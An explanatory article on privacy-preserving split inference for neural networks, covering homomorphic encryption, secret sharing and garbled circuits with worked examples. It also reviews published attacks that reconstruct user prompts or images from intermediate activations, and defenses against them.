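# Split inference between edge devices and cloud GPUs with homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation

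## What is split inference, and what do homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation add to it?

Split inference runs a trained neural network on two machines. The user's device computes one part of the model and a server computes the rest, so the device sends the server intermediate numbers, called activations, instead of the user's text or image. Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) protocols let several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. Adding these two techniques to split inference lets a cloud company's graphics processor (GPU) work on a query that nobody at the company can read.

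A language model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which would fill the memory of most phones. Compressed models fit but are often less accurate, as Fan and Wang point out in *What Does the Server See?* (2026), and companies that have spent heavily on a model are reluctant to hand out copies. Sending the whole query to a server solves both problems, but it shows the server's operator the user's medical question or diary entry. Split inference is a compromise: the phone runs the first few blocks of the model and the server runs the rest. The place where the computation passes from one machine to the other is called the cut point.

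Split inference predates chatbots. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Neurosurgeon, a system that estimated the time and energy each layer of an image-recognition network would take and used those estimates to choose where to split the network. Splitting a language model is more complicated because the last layers produce the answer. In Fan and Wang's version, the server picks each next word, so it has access to the reply even though it never receives the question. In *RAC* (2026), the device runs the first and last layers and the cloud runs the middle ones. Activations therefore cross the network in both directions, and the words of the answer appear only on the device.

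### Inside one transformer block

A neural network is a sequence of layers, most of which have a linear part followed by a nonlinear part. The linear part multiplies the inputs by weights, sums the products and adds a bias b, giving y = Wx + b. The nonlinear part applies a function to the result. The simplest example is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next.

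Language models arrange such layers in near-identical transformer blocks. The model first replaces each token (a word or a piece of one) with a list of numbers, which the blocks then rework. BERT-base, a small Google model and a common test case in this field, has 12 blocks and uses 768 numbers per token (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *EncFormer*). A 128-token text is therefore a table of 98,304 numbers at every boundary between blocks. If the model is split at one of these boundaries, that table crosses the network.

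Each block begins with attention, the step in which tokens draw information from one another. Three weight matrices turn the table into queries (Q), keys (K) and values (V), which is linear work. The block then computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

where d is the length of one query. The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax, a nonlinear step, turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the block uses these weights to average the values. After one more weight matrix comes the feed-forward part, which widens each token's list from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) and narrows it again. In between sit layer normalizations, which rescale each list and need a division by a square root.

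For 128 tokens, the weight matrices of one such block require about 906 million multiplications, while GELU applies to 393,216 numbers and softmax produces 196,608. Nearly all the arithmetic is therefore linear. Cryptographers usually count the product QKᵀ as linear too, because it consists only of multiplications and additions, although both of its factors are computed from the user's text and neither is a weight matrix.

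### What a server can do with a ciphertext

Most encrypted machine learning uses an HE scheme called CKKS, which handles approximate arithmetic on real numbers. The phone creates the keys, keeps the secret key, and gives the server only a public key and some "evaluation" keys, which help with computing but do not decrypt anything.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, write a CKKS ciphertext as a pair (a, b) with

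b = −a·s + m + e (mod Q)

Here m is the message, s is the secret key, a is a random value and e is a small random error. All arithmetic wraps around at a large number Q, the modulus (not the query matrix above). Whoever holds s can compute a·s + b to get m + e, which is close enough to m. The pair looks random to anyone else. If the server adds two ciphertexts part by part, the result decrypts to m₁ + m₂ + e₁ + e₂, so the server has added two numbers it cannot read. Multiplication takes more steps but uses the same idea. Because the symbols stand for long polynomials, a single ciphertext can hold tens of thousands of numbers.

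The error e is also the scheme's weak point, because every operation makes it grow. The scheme cannot drop it, since without it anyone could work out the key with a little algebra on ciphertexts whose contents they know. Multiplication also uses up a limited supply of "levels". CKKS stores a fraction as a large integer by multiplying it by a fixed scale, so the product of two stored numbers carries that scale twice. The server divides one copy out, which shrinks the modulus Q by the same factor and uses up one level. In the setup used in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026), a fresh supply is 13 levels, far fewer than a transformer needs from end to end.

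In bootstrapping, the server in effect runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key, to produce a new ciphertext of the same message that allows more multiplications. HE that can repeat this to support computations of any length is called fully homomorphic encryption (FHE). On an Nvidia H100, a data-center GPU, Kanpak and Unat measured one bootstrap at 368 milliseconds, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication.

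The server cannot read the encrypted values it computes on, so it cannot test whether a number is negative or branch depending on whether a value is large or small. In Kanpak and Unat's system, the server chooses the next word of a reply without learning which word it chose, but it must run the whole vocabulary through the computation every time. Nonlinear steps are also hard. ReLU depends on a sign the server cannot read, and softmax needs exponentials and a division, while CKKS offers only addition and multiplication. The usual solution is a polynomial that approximates the function over the expected range of inputs.

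Researchers disagree about how accurate these approximations are. In *Breaking the Layer Barrier*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the open-source FHE system NEXUS and found errors of up to 297% in its nonlinear approximations, which they say seriously harm accuracy unless the model is retrained. In *Beyond Latency*, Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) cite the result NEXUS's developers reported for BERT-base, an accuracy drop of only 0.2 to 0.4%. Both figures can be right, since one is a worst-case error and the other a benchmark average, but they support different conclusions. Newer evidence favors the more optimistic view of accuracy. In *SoK*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) count 20 CKKS systems that run language models of up to 8 billion parameters end to end, and find that good approximations preserve accuracy up to that size. HE can therefore handle nonlinear steps, despite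 the common claim that it can't, but it does so slowly. Al Badawi and colleagues put encrypted inference at roughly four orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference.

### What two parties can do with shares

MPC instead hides numbers by splitting them. Suppose the secret is 7 and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so only the last two digits count. The phone draws a random number, say 62, keeps it, and sends the server 45. These two numbers, called secret shares, add up to 107, which wraps to 7. The server can't learn anything about the secret from 45, because any other secret could have produced 45 with a different random number.

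A second secret, 5, can be split into 90 on the phone and 15 on the server. To add the two secrets, each side adds its own shares. The phone gets 152, which wraps to 52, and the server gets 60. Those add up to 112, which wraps to 12, the right answer, and neither side has sent a message. Multiplying a secret by a number that both sides know is just as easy.

Multiplying the two secrets by each other is not. Written out, (62 + 45) × (90 + 15) contains the terms 62 × 15 and 45 × 90, and each of these needs one number from the phone and one from the server. The standard remedy is a Beaver triple: random numbers a and b and their product c, which the two sides hold in shares before the query arrives. Say a = 31, b = 83 and c = 73 (the last two digits of 2,573). The parties reveal to each other only the differences 7 − 31, which wraps to 76, and 5 − 83, which wraps to 22. As a and b are random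 and serve only once, these differences give nothing away. The product is then

c + 76·b + 22·a + 76·22

and each side can compute its share of that sum alone. It comes to 8,735, or 35. The preparation of triples belongs to what Huang and colleagues call the offline phase. Revealing the differences belongs to the online phase, and it takes an exchange of messages. Multiplications that do not depend on each other can share one exchange; those that follow one another cannot.

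Nonlinear steps need even more exchanges. Let the numbers from 50 to 99 stand for negatives, so that −7 is 93. The phone's share can be 62 whether the secret is 7 (with 45 on the server) or −7 (with 31). Neither party can tell the sign from its own share, so they have to work it out jointly, usually by re-sharing the number bit by bit and comparing the bits. One common tool is oblivious transfer, in which one party offers two messages and the other chooses one to receive. The sender doesn't learn which message was chosen, and the receiver doesn't learn the other one. The answer is exact or very nearly so, but the exchanges add delay. Huang and colleagues assume a round-trip time of 70 milliseconds between distant machines, at which a hundred successive exchanges take seven seconds, not counting computation.

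Who holds the shares affects both privacy and how much the phone has to do. *A Survey on Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Inference* (Baranski, 2024) describes a popular arrangement in which the phone gives its shares to two servers and can then go offline. The data stays private only if the servers' operators don't combine their shares. Keeping one of the shares on the phone removes that risk, but the phone then has to stay connected and do its part of the computation until the end.

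### Why the two are combined

In MPC, the additions inside a linear layer need no communication. The multiplications are harder because the phone may not see the server's weights, and the server may not see the phone's share of the activation. Multiplying a weight by that share therefore combines two secrets, and one block of BERT-base needs hundreds of millions of such multiplications. CrypTFlow2, an early system that did this work by oblivious transfer, moved 370.84 gigabytes to classify a single image with the network ResNet-50, according to the review *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

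HE suits the linear layers. The phone encrypts its numbers, and the server multiplies them by unencrypted weights. The two exchange no messages until the layer is finished. MPC suits the nonlinear steps better because it gives an accurate result after a few exchanges, while HE has to use long polynomials. A hybrid protocol therefore runs the linear layers under HE and the nonlinear steps under MPC, converting between ciphertexts and shares at each change. Such a protocol can often avoid bootstrapping. Zhu and colleagues use none, because each conversion from shares back to HE produces a fresh ciphertext.

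In 2016, CryptoNets used HE alone and replaced the network's nonlinear steps with squaring, so the network had to be retrained. MiniONN then combined HE, secret shares and another MPC technique so that networks could keep their ReLUs. Gazelle made the HE part faster in 2018, and Baranski reports that it ran about a thousand times faster than the pure-HE approach on small images.

The lead has narrowed since. Zhu and colleagues report that their hybrid protocol runs BERT-base 1.9 to 3.5 times faster than two FHE-only systems on the same software base. Park and colleagues, who work on FHE, object that MPC keeps the client busy through many rounds of communication, which is a bigger problem for a phone with a poor connection than for two machines in a laboratory. Huang and colleagues compared pure MPC with pure FHE and expect hybrids to fall in between, though they did not test any. The case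 for combining HE and MPC therefore rests on speed and accuracy under given network conditions, not on computations that HE cannot do.

### Who is to be kept out

Three parties come up throughout this literature, and they want different things.

The first is the semi-honest, or "honest-but-curious", server. Its operator follows the protocol but tries to infer the user's input from the messages it receives. Fan and Wang assume this adversary knows the full model, including the layers that run on the phone, and has as much computing power as it needs. Most research assumes a semi-honest server. A malicious server, which would break the protocol to learn more, is more realistic, but Zeng and colleagues note that defenses against it usually add more overhead.

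The model owner is often the same company in another role, one in which it distrusts the user. It wants to earn money from the model without letting customers copy the weights, and it relies on the protocol to reveal only the final result to them. This protection is incomplete. Zhu and colleagues, like most others, assume that both sides know the model's architecture and that only the weights stay secret. Cryptography also doesn't limit what a customer can infer about the training data from the answers to many queries, a risk that Baranski lists separately. Split inference also gives the user access to whatever layers run on the phone.

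An outside eavesdropper sits on the network between the user's device and the server, on the same Wi-Fi or at an internet provider, and wants to know what the user asked. Ordinary web encryption already hides the contents of the messages from the eavesdropper, but not their size, number and timing. An intruder who breaks into the server sees whatever the server sees, so only a defense against the server itself will help.

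### Three arrangements that look alike

Descriptions of "private" or "encrypted" split inference can refer to any of three arrangements, and the differences decide whom they keep out.

In plain split inference, the phone may encrypt the activations in transit, but the server decrypts them on arrival because its GPU computes on unencrypted data. This encryption stops eavesdroppers but does little to protect the input from the server, which can often reconstruct it from the activations.

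The second arrangement protects the values from the first layer to the last. In Zhu and colleagues' protocol, every intermediate value is either a ciphertext that only the phone can decrypt or a pair of shares. The phone therefore doesn't need to run any layers itself, and many papers on hybrid protocols never mention a cut point. Splitting the network can still be combined with encryption. In *Pacifo* (2026), a design for image classifiers, the model owner has adapted only the final layers of a publicly available network. The phone runs the public layers unencrypted, encrypts the resulting activation and sends it to the server, which runs the adapted layers, the ones worth protecting, under HE. Running the public layers is less work for the phone than the encryption and decryption it has to do anyway.

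The third is a mixture, which protects some values or layers and leaves the rest readable. Readable values could reveal something about the secret if they depend on it. *Encrypt What Matters* (Backour, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) avoids this dependence. The user marks a sensitive region of a picture, such as a face, and the phone encrypts only that region. The server computes whatever the region cannot influence without encryption, and keeps everything else encrypted. For a region covering 2% of the picture, this cut the time for a slimmed-down version of the image network VGG-11 from 4,518 seconds to 251 on a laptop. The paper predicts no gain for a vision transformer, because attention lets every part of the picture influence every other part almost at once. Park and colleagues do something similar with text, where only the last 128 of 4,096 tokens are secret. The secret tokens must come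 last because, in a model like theirs, Llama-2-7B, a token draws only on the tokens before it, so the public part of the prompt never picks up anything from the secret part.

Protecting only some of a network's layers can expose the user's data, because the server sees activations computed directly from the secret input. *C2PI* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) runs only the first layers of an image network under MPC, then lets the server see the activations and finish alone. This made inference up to 3.88 times faster but gave up the formal privacy guarantee for the user's data. Instead, the system switches to readable activations at the depth where known attacks no longer recover a recognizable picture. A stronger attack developed in the same paper moved that depth from just after the seventh layer to the ninth for one network and set of images.

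## What can the cloud reconstruct from activations it can read?

In the language model Mistral 7B, an activation is a list of 4,096 numbers per token. None of these numbers stands for a letter or a word, but a server that reads them may still be able to recover much of the input. Michael Cunningham's *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* reports an attack that recovered more than half of the tokens. This conflicts with the paper's introduction, which describes activations as abstract geometric objects and calls recovering the input from them "computationally intractable without access to the embedding matrices", the tables that turn each token into its first list of numbers. If the introduction were right, plain split inference would already be private and the cryptography would be unnecessary.

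### A working system and an attack on it

In Cunningham's system, the user's desktop computer, which has an RTX 3090 graphics card, runs Mistral 7B's embedding table, the first two and last two of its 32 layers, and the final step that picks a word. A rented A100, a data-center GPU, runs the 28 layers in between. At two bytes per number, each token's activation takes up about 8 kilobytes, and one activation travels in each direction for every token of the reply.

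Most of the time needed to generate each token was network delay. With a round-trip time of about 78 milliseconds, one token took 120 milliseconds, of which the network accounted for 77, the local card for 26 and the A100 for 16. This gave a speed of 8.3 tokens a second. Cunningham raised it to as much as 9.3 with lookahead decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead and checks them in a single round trip, though each trip yielded only about 1.2 tokens on average. Program code, which is repetitive, reached 10.5 tokens a second, while creative writing got no faster. A model with 12 billion weights ran almost as fast, because the network delay was the same.

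These speeds are comfortable for reading a chat reply. But the RTX 3090 can run all of Mistral 7B by itself at about 39 tokens a second, so the split is only useful for models that do not fit on the device. For models with 70 billion or more weights, Cunningham gives only estimates.

To test privacy, Cunningham trained a small neural network on about 880 examples to predict each token from its activation alone. It identified 58.8% of the test tokens correctly with two layers on the device, 44 to 45% with four or six, and 34.8% with eight. Always guessing common tokens would score 3 to 5%. The test set had only 221 tokens and results varied by about 10% between runs, so the overall decline is more reliable than the difference between any two adjacent depths.

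This attack refutes the claim of intractability as worded. The guessing network never used the embedding matrix. It needed only examples of activations paired with the right tokens, and 880 tokens is a page or two of text. The difficulty of getting such pairs protects the user, but anyone who has the layers that run on the device can produce as many pairs as they like. Cunningham is inconsistent about whether the attacker has these layers: the server lacks them in the threat model, but the attacker has them in the list of limitations. Mistral 7B is a public model, so anyone can get its layers. Cunningham recommends that each organization fine-tune its local layers (train them a little further) and keep the result secret, but did not test whether this works.

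Cunningham claims less in the privacy analysis than in the introduction, promising only that raw text never leaves the device and calling the 59% a lower bound on what an attacker could do. Cunningham also points out that the reply is as exposed as the question, since the activations the cloud sends back are only two layers away from the output text.

### When the server has the device's layers

Fan and Wang assume the opposite, a passive server that has all the weights. This assumption fits a commercial service better, because the company that runs the server usually also wrote the software on the phone. Their attack, ActInv, searches for an input that would have produced the activations the server received. During the search the input can be any list of numbers, and at the end the attack replaces each token's numbers with those of the nearest real token.

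The attack was tested on ten models, six from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and four from the Falcon3 family, with between 0.6 billion and 30 billion weights. The phone ran the first five blocks. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general questions averaging 36 tokens, and iCliniq, a set of 7,321 exchanges between patients and doctors averaging 112 tokens. Precision, the share of reconstructed tokens that were right, was above 95% for every model on both sets. Recall, the share of the original tokens that the attack found, was above 92%. For the Qwen3 models, both figures were above 98%.

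Cunningham's network, with six layers on the device, got 45%. The models and texts differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the gap comes mainly from what each attacker knows. A server with the device's layers can test any guess by computing the activations that guess would produce. Cunningham's attacker had to learn the relation between activations and tokens from 880 examples, and looked at each position separately.

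*Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) reports accuracies above 90% for two attacks and typically above 50% for a third that works under tighter constraints. When Fan and Wang ran one of these attacks, which trains a separate model to map activations to tokens, it scored only 43% on Qwen3-8B. When attackers have to learn the mapping, their accuracy evidently depends a great deal on the training data and the setup, so a low score is weak evidence of safety.

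Cunningham calls keeping more layers on the device the most effective defense in the paper, and each layer adds only about 3 milliseconds. But it does very little against an attacker who has the model's weights. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, tried to reconstruct 1,000 web texts of up to 50 tokens from activations at six depths. Even at layer 26, they recovered every token of 100% of the texts from Gemma-2-2B and 99.7% from Llama-3.1-8B. Extra layers do seem to magnify any damage the phone does to the activations before sending them. When Fan and Wang had the phone delete half of the numbers, precision on Qwen3-0.6B fell from 99.8% with two local blocks to 77.7% with seven.

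The attacks take minutes of computation, which would not deter anyone with a particular target. ActInv took 7.2 minutes per prompt for Qwen3-8B on an RTX 4090, a consumer card, and Thomas and colleagues needed about two minutes for 50 tokens. At these rates, reading every query from millions of users would be expensive for a company.

### Why the text survives the layers

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different texts practically never produce the same activation in standard language models. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The result holds even though many parts of a neural network discard information. For example, ReLU turns both −3 and −5 into zero, and normalization gives the same result for a list of numbers and for that list doubled.

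The proof considers two different prompts s and s′ and the activations r that the model computes at their last token. These depend on the model's weights θ. Let

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

be the squared distance between the two activations. It is zero exactly when the prompts collide. If all the model's parts are smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic, as GELU and softmax are), then so is h. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a polynomial in one variable is either zero throughout or zero at a few isolated points. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one choice of weights for which the two activations differ, which rules out the first case. Random starting weights then have probability zero of landing on a collision. A step of ordinary training can stretch and bend the space of possible weights but cannot squash a region with volume into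 a set without any, so training doesn't create collisions either.

A direct search for collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, found none in six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair in the first layer was 0.001 apart, a thousand times the threshold for a collision, and the smallest distance in the last layer was 0.62.

Each activation belongs to only one text, and in these models a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. An attacker can therefore recover the text one token at a time. For ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, this takes at most 320,000 checks, although there are about 10⁴⁵ possible texts. SipIt, an attack that Nikolaou and colleagues built on this property, exactly recovered all of 100 twenty-token prompts from the small model GPT-2, in 28 seconds on average. It also made no errors on 50 ten-token prompts with versions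 of Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1-8B whose weights had been rounded to four bits.

SipIt needs the weights of the device's layers and the activations at every position. Plain split inference gives the cloud the activations, so only keeping those weights secret would prevent the attack. Exact recovery from the last position alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. If the activations contain errors, recovery is guaranteed only while each error is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates, so added noise might work as a defense.

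The theorem also doesn't fully support Fan and Wang's claim that their attack, ActInv, inherits its guarantee of exact recovery. The theorem covers real texts, but ActInv searches among arbitrary lists of numbers, two of which might produce the same activation. The evidence for ActInv is its measured results, which are strong enough without the theorem.

Nikolaou and colleagues also argue that if activations determine the text exactly, a company that stores or transmits them is handling the user's words and should have the same data-protection duties as if it held the prompt.

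### Pictures

Attacks on split image networks came earlier than attacks on text, and their problem is harder. Attackers recovering text can usually correct a near miss by choosing the closest token from a fixed list, but pictures have no such list, so attackers can only approximate them. The pioneering attack, rMLE, adjusted a random picture until its activations came close to the target, with a penalty for rough, speckled results. Another early method, IN, trained a network to turn activations directly into pictures. GLASS later limited the search to pictures that could be generated by a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network trained to produce realistic images.

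*Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents progressive feature optimization, which adjusts the GAN's internal stages in order, from those that control the overall face to those that fill in detail. The server again has all the weights. The main target was ResNet-18, an image classifier, running on celebrity portraits of 64 by 64 pixels. The GAN was trained on portraits of other people from the same collection.

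Pixel accuracy is measured in decibels, and a score 10 decibels lower means ten times the squared error. At the earliest of three cut points, the attack's reconstructions scored 33.1, against 29.3 for GLASS and 24.1 for rMLE. At the latest, they scored 21.8, against 20.3 and 14.1. So a later cut point reduces the attacker's accuracy much more with pictures than with text. When the GAN was trained on a different collection of faces, the attack's score fell to 31.9 at the earliest cut point and 18.9 at the latest. An attacker who could query the device's layers but not see their weights scored 19.3 at the earliest cut point and 14.3 at the latest.

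Any attack that uses a GAN fills in details the activations leave undetermined with whatever is typical of faces, so a sharp portrait may be partly invented. Qiu and colleagues measured how closely the reconstructions matched the original pictures but did not test whether a human viewer or a face-recognition program could identify the person shown. Still, their attack improved on the best earlier one at all three cut points, so it is risky to choose a cut point by finding where today's attacks fail, as C2PI does.

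Three defenses lowered the score at the earliest cut point from 33.1. NoPeek, which trains the classifier so that its activations carry less information about the picture, lowered it the most, to 22.4. Siamese Defense, another training method, lowered it to 29.1, and DISCO, which removes selected parts of the activation, lowered it to 31.2.

### Noise and deletion

The simplest defense for text is to add random noise to the activations before they leave the phone. Fan and Wang tested noise with a variance between 0.0001 and 1, and had GPT-4o grade the resulting replies from 0 to 4. On Qwen3-0.6B, raising the variance from 0.0001 to 0.1 lowered the average grade from 3.16 to 2.64, but the attack still had a precision of 94.5%. A variance of 1 stopped the attack, reducing its precision to 3.6%, but the grade fell to 0.54. On Falcon3-1B, the same variance resulted in a grade of 0.53, yet 79%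 of the reconstructed tokens were still correct.

Thomas and colleagues found the same pattern when they added noise to the token embeddings of Gemma-2-2B. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced the model's score on LiveBench, a broad test of ability, to 5.8% of normal. Their reconstructions still scored 0.91 for overlap with the original, where 1 is a perfect match. Modest errors hardly affect the attacker, who only has to tell one token from another, but the model carries them through all its layers.

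Fan and Wang tried to measure which layers resist inversion. Suppose the attacker knows a layer's output with a small error δ. Working backwards gives the layer's input with an error Δ, and for small errors

δ ≈ ΔJ

where J, the Jacobian, records how strongly each output responds to each input. A layer that halves its input turns an error of 0.1 in the output into 0.2 in the reconstructed input, while a layer that doubles its input shrinks the error to 0.05. The Perturbation Amplification Factor (PAF) is meant to capture this growth, averaged over random errors, so that a high value marks a layer that is hard to invert. In Falcon3-1B the values ran from 0.116 to 5.281. Nonlinear activation functions scored low in all four models tested, and Fan and Wang conclude that these are weak links.

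The published formula does not support that reading. For a layer with one input, one output and slope j, the error is multiplied by 1/j. The PAF formula gives j/√(j² + 1), up to a constant, which increases with j while the true factor decreases. The paper's own check does not support the reading either. Fan and Wang expected that removing a high-PAF layer would make the attack more successful, which would give a positive correlation, but they report correlations between −0.59 and −0.81. The ranking of layers is therefore doubtful, although the attack results do not depend on it.

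Their defense, PriPert, does not depend on it either. It relies on the sounder idea that changes to the activation hurt the attacker more in some directions than in others. The version they recommend deletes numbers from the activation. Ordinary sparsification deletes the smallest numbers, whereas PriPert chooses its deletions to cause the largest reconstruction error. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B on AlpacaEval, where the grade is the average of accuracy and completeness.

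| Share of numbers deleted | Sparsification: precision of attack | Sparsification: grade of reply | PriPert: precision of attack | PriPert: grade of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.95% | 3.51 | 92.67% | 3.75 |
| 30% | 99.11% | 2.73 | 74.03% | 3.33 |
| 50% | 97.38% | 1.95 | 47.80% | 2.73 |
| 70% | 82.90% | 1.78 | 26.34% | 2.46 |
| 90% | 45.83% | 1.47 | 19.45% | 2.17 |

PriPert is clearly the better of the two, but it may not be good enough. Fan and Wang favor deleting about half of the numbers, which lowers the grade by a full point compared with deleting a tenth. The total drop is unknown because they give no grade for undefended replies. A precision of 48% can also still reveal the subject. In their own example, a question about why some people like being frightened, the reconstruction at this setting is mostly gibberish but contains "enjoy the sensation", "scared" and "roller coast".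 In a medical question, the name of a disease might be the only word that matters. The iCliniq questions were harder to protect, which Fan and Wang attribute to their distinctive medical vocabulary.

The defense also takes 4.4 seconds of computation on the device per 1,000 tokens, compared with about one second for the simpler methods. Fan and Wang measured this on an RTX 4090, and a phone would be slower. Protecting only privacy-sensitive words cut the time to 1.16 seconds.

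Fan and Wang also present a theorem that a large enough perturbation makes it impossible to find the true token by looking for the nearest one, but it fails in a simple case. If the true token is at 0 and its only neighbor is at 1, an error of 0.6 is more than half the distance between them, as the theorem requires. But if the error points away from the neighbor, the reconstruction lands at −0.6, and the true token is still the nearest. PriPert's protection has therefore been shown only by experiment, against particular attacks. These include three earlier attacks, the best of which dropped from 95.6% to 46.1% on Qwen3-8B. Fan and Wang argue that ActInv is already adapted to the defense, because the way it compares activations is insensitive to deleted numbers. They did not test an attack that exploits how PriPert chooses which numbers to delete.

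### Shuffling

Some systems let the server read activations, but only in shuffled order. Shuffling takes almost no computation and does not change the numbers, so the replies stay exact. There are also more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰ possible orders for a list of 768 numbers. *CENTAUR* (December 2024), which describes one such system, stated that nobody had yet compromised shuffled transformer activations.

Five months later, Thomas and colleagues recovered text from shuffled activations. Their attack sorts the numbers in each token's activation by size, which gives the same result however they were shuffled, so it does not have to try the possible orders. The sorted list turned out to be distinctive enough to identify the token. Shuffling the tokens as well adds little protection, because each token's activation depends on the tokens before it and so carries traces of its place in the text. With both kinds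 of shuffling, the attack perfectly recovered between 99.0% and 99.9% of texts from Gemma-2-2B, depending on the layer, and between 97.6% and 98.9% from Llama-3.1-8B.

Thomas and colleagues conclude that their attack breaks three published schemes, PermLLM, STIP and Centaur. STIP and Centaur hide the embedding table from the server, which should make guesses harder to test, but many models reuse that table, transposed, as the final layer that picks words, and the server has a shuffled copy of that layer. Both schemes also rely on a theorem showing that shuffled activations have a low average "distance correlation" with the input. Thomas and colleagues prove that one quantity can be recoverable from another even when their distance correlation is lower than that of a pair where recovery is impossible. The theorem also treats each token separately, so it doesn't account for the dependence between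 tokens that the attack exploits. They did not break a shuffle that can move any number to any position in the whole table of activations, including across tokens.

Shuffling and noise work better together than either does alone. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, too little to affect Gemma's LiveBench score, reduced the overlap between reconstruction and original from 1.00 to 0.07 when the activations were also shuffled. With noise alone, the overlap was 0.93. Slight noise can reorder numbers that are close together, which disrupts a comparison that relies on sorting. Thomas and colleagues warned that an extended attack might still succeed. In the conference version, *Hidden No More* (2025), they describe the attack as effective against various defenses based on shuffling and noise, so there is little reason to rely on the combination.

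Thomas, Zahran and colleagues propose a scheme called Cascade, which divides a prompt's tokens among several parties so that none of them holds the activations for the whole text. In *Cascade*, a post about the design, they explain that their attack works because different prompts never lead to the same activations, even when the activations are reordered. The scheme builds on this explanation, and they report that it withstands both their attack and earlier ones. It requires several parties who do not pool their pieces, much like two-server MPC.

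Another way out is to add a disturbance that the user can later remove exactly. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, do this in a system called Talaria. It hides an activation E by adding a random mask M, and the server multiplies the sum by its weights W:

(E + M)W = EW + MW

Subtracting MW leaves EW, the correct result, so the reply is identical to the original model's. In Talaria's tests, the masks reduced the share of tokens an attacker could recover from over 97.5% to 1.34% on average, but this result holds only for the attacks tested. Talaria makes its masks by combining patterns from a fixed set that the server knows, so the masks lack the perfect secrecy of freshly drawn secret shares.

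The subtraction works only because the layer is linear. GELU(E + M) does not equal GELU(E) + GELU(M), so no simple correction recovers the right answer after a nonlinear step. Talaria performs those steps on unmasked numbers inside a confidential virtual machine, a part of the cloud's hardware that is meant to be hidden from the operator.

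## How does a hybrid protocol carry one layer between device and cloud?

Talaria has to unmask the activations for every nonlinear step and relies on protected hardware to hide them during that step. A hybrid protocol keeps them masked throughout. After each linear layer, the device holds the masked result and the server holds the mask, and the two compute the nonlinear step together by MPC. *Gazelle* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) set out this routine for image classifiers. Later systems have replaced most of its parts but still alternate between linear layers and jointly computed nonlinear steps.

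### A linear layer with two weights

For example, a layer with inputs 3 and 5 and weights 2 and 4 computes 2·3 + 4·5 = 26. All arithmetic wraps around at 64. Only the device has the inputs, and only the server has the weights.

The device generates the keys and keeps the secret one, which Zhu and colleagues describe as standard for hybrid protocols. The server receives evaluation keys. Some of these keep the result from growing when the server multiplies two ciphertexts, and others let it move numbers around inside a ciphertext.

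The device then encrypts 3 and 5 and sends them. The server multiplies them by 2 and 4, adds the products, and has a ciphertext of 26 that it cannot read.

If the cloud sent this ciphertext back unchanged, the device could use the result to work out the layer's weights. It would decrypt 26 and learn that three times the first weight plus five times the second equals 26. A second query would give it another equation, and two equations are usually enough to find two weights. For a layer with 768 inputs, 768 suitable queries would be enough.

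So the server draws a random mask, 50, and subtracts it under encryption. The result is 26 − 50 = −24, which wraps to 40. The device decrypts 40 and keeps it as its share, and the server keeps 50. Together they make 90, which wraps to 26. (In Gazelle the server adds the mask instead, so its share is the mask with the sign reversed.)

Neither share alone reveals 26. The device's 40 could have come from a result of 0 with a mask of 24, a result of 1 with a mask of 25, and so on, and the server was equally likely to draw any of these masks. The server drew its share, 50, without knowing the result. It must draw a new mask for each result. If it used 50 again for the next one, the device could subtract one of its two shares from the other and learn the difference between the results.

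A subtler leak comes from the small error inside every ciphertext. The server's multiplications change that error in a way that depends on the weights, and the device could examine it because it has the secret key. Juvekar and colleagues therefore require "function privacy", meaning that the returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the computation to the key's owner except the decrypted result. A common way to achieve this is to add a much larger random error that hides the weight-dependent one.

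### ReLU when nobody knows the sign

The numbers from 32 to 63 stand for negatives, so ReLU should leave 26 unchanged and turn −26, stored as 38, into zero. With the same mask, −26 would have given the device 52 instead of 40, and the device cannot tell from either number whether the original was positive.

Gazelle solves this with a garbled circuit, a technique that goes back to the computer scientist Andrew Yao. One party writes the function as a network of logic gates. It assigns two random keys to every wire, one for 0 and one for 1, and encrypts each entry in a gate's output table under the matching pair of input keys. For an AND gate, three of the four entries contain the output wire's key for 0 and one contains its key for 1. The other party has only one key per input wire, so it can open only one entry, which gives it a key for the next gate. It never learns which bit a key stands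 for. It gets the keys for its own inputs by oblivious transfer, so the party that built the circuit doesn't learn those inputs.

In Gazelle, the circuit adds the two shares, subtracts the modulus if the sum has passed it, and checks whether the result lies in the negative half of the range. If it does, the circuit outputs zero; otherwise it outputs the value. In both cases a new mask from the server hides the output. If that mask is 11, the device receives 26 − 11 = 15. For −26 it would have received 0 − 11, which wraps around to 53. The device can't tell from either number whether the original value was positive or negative.

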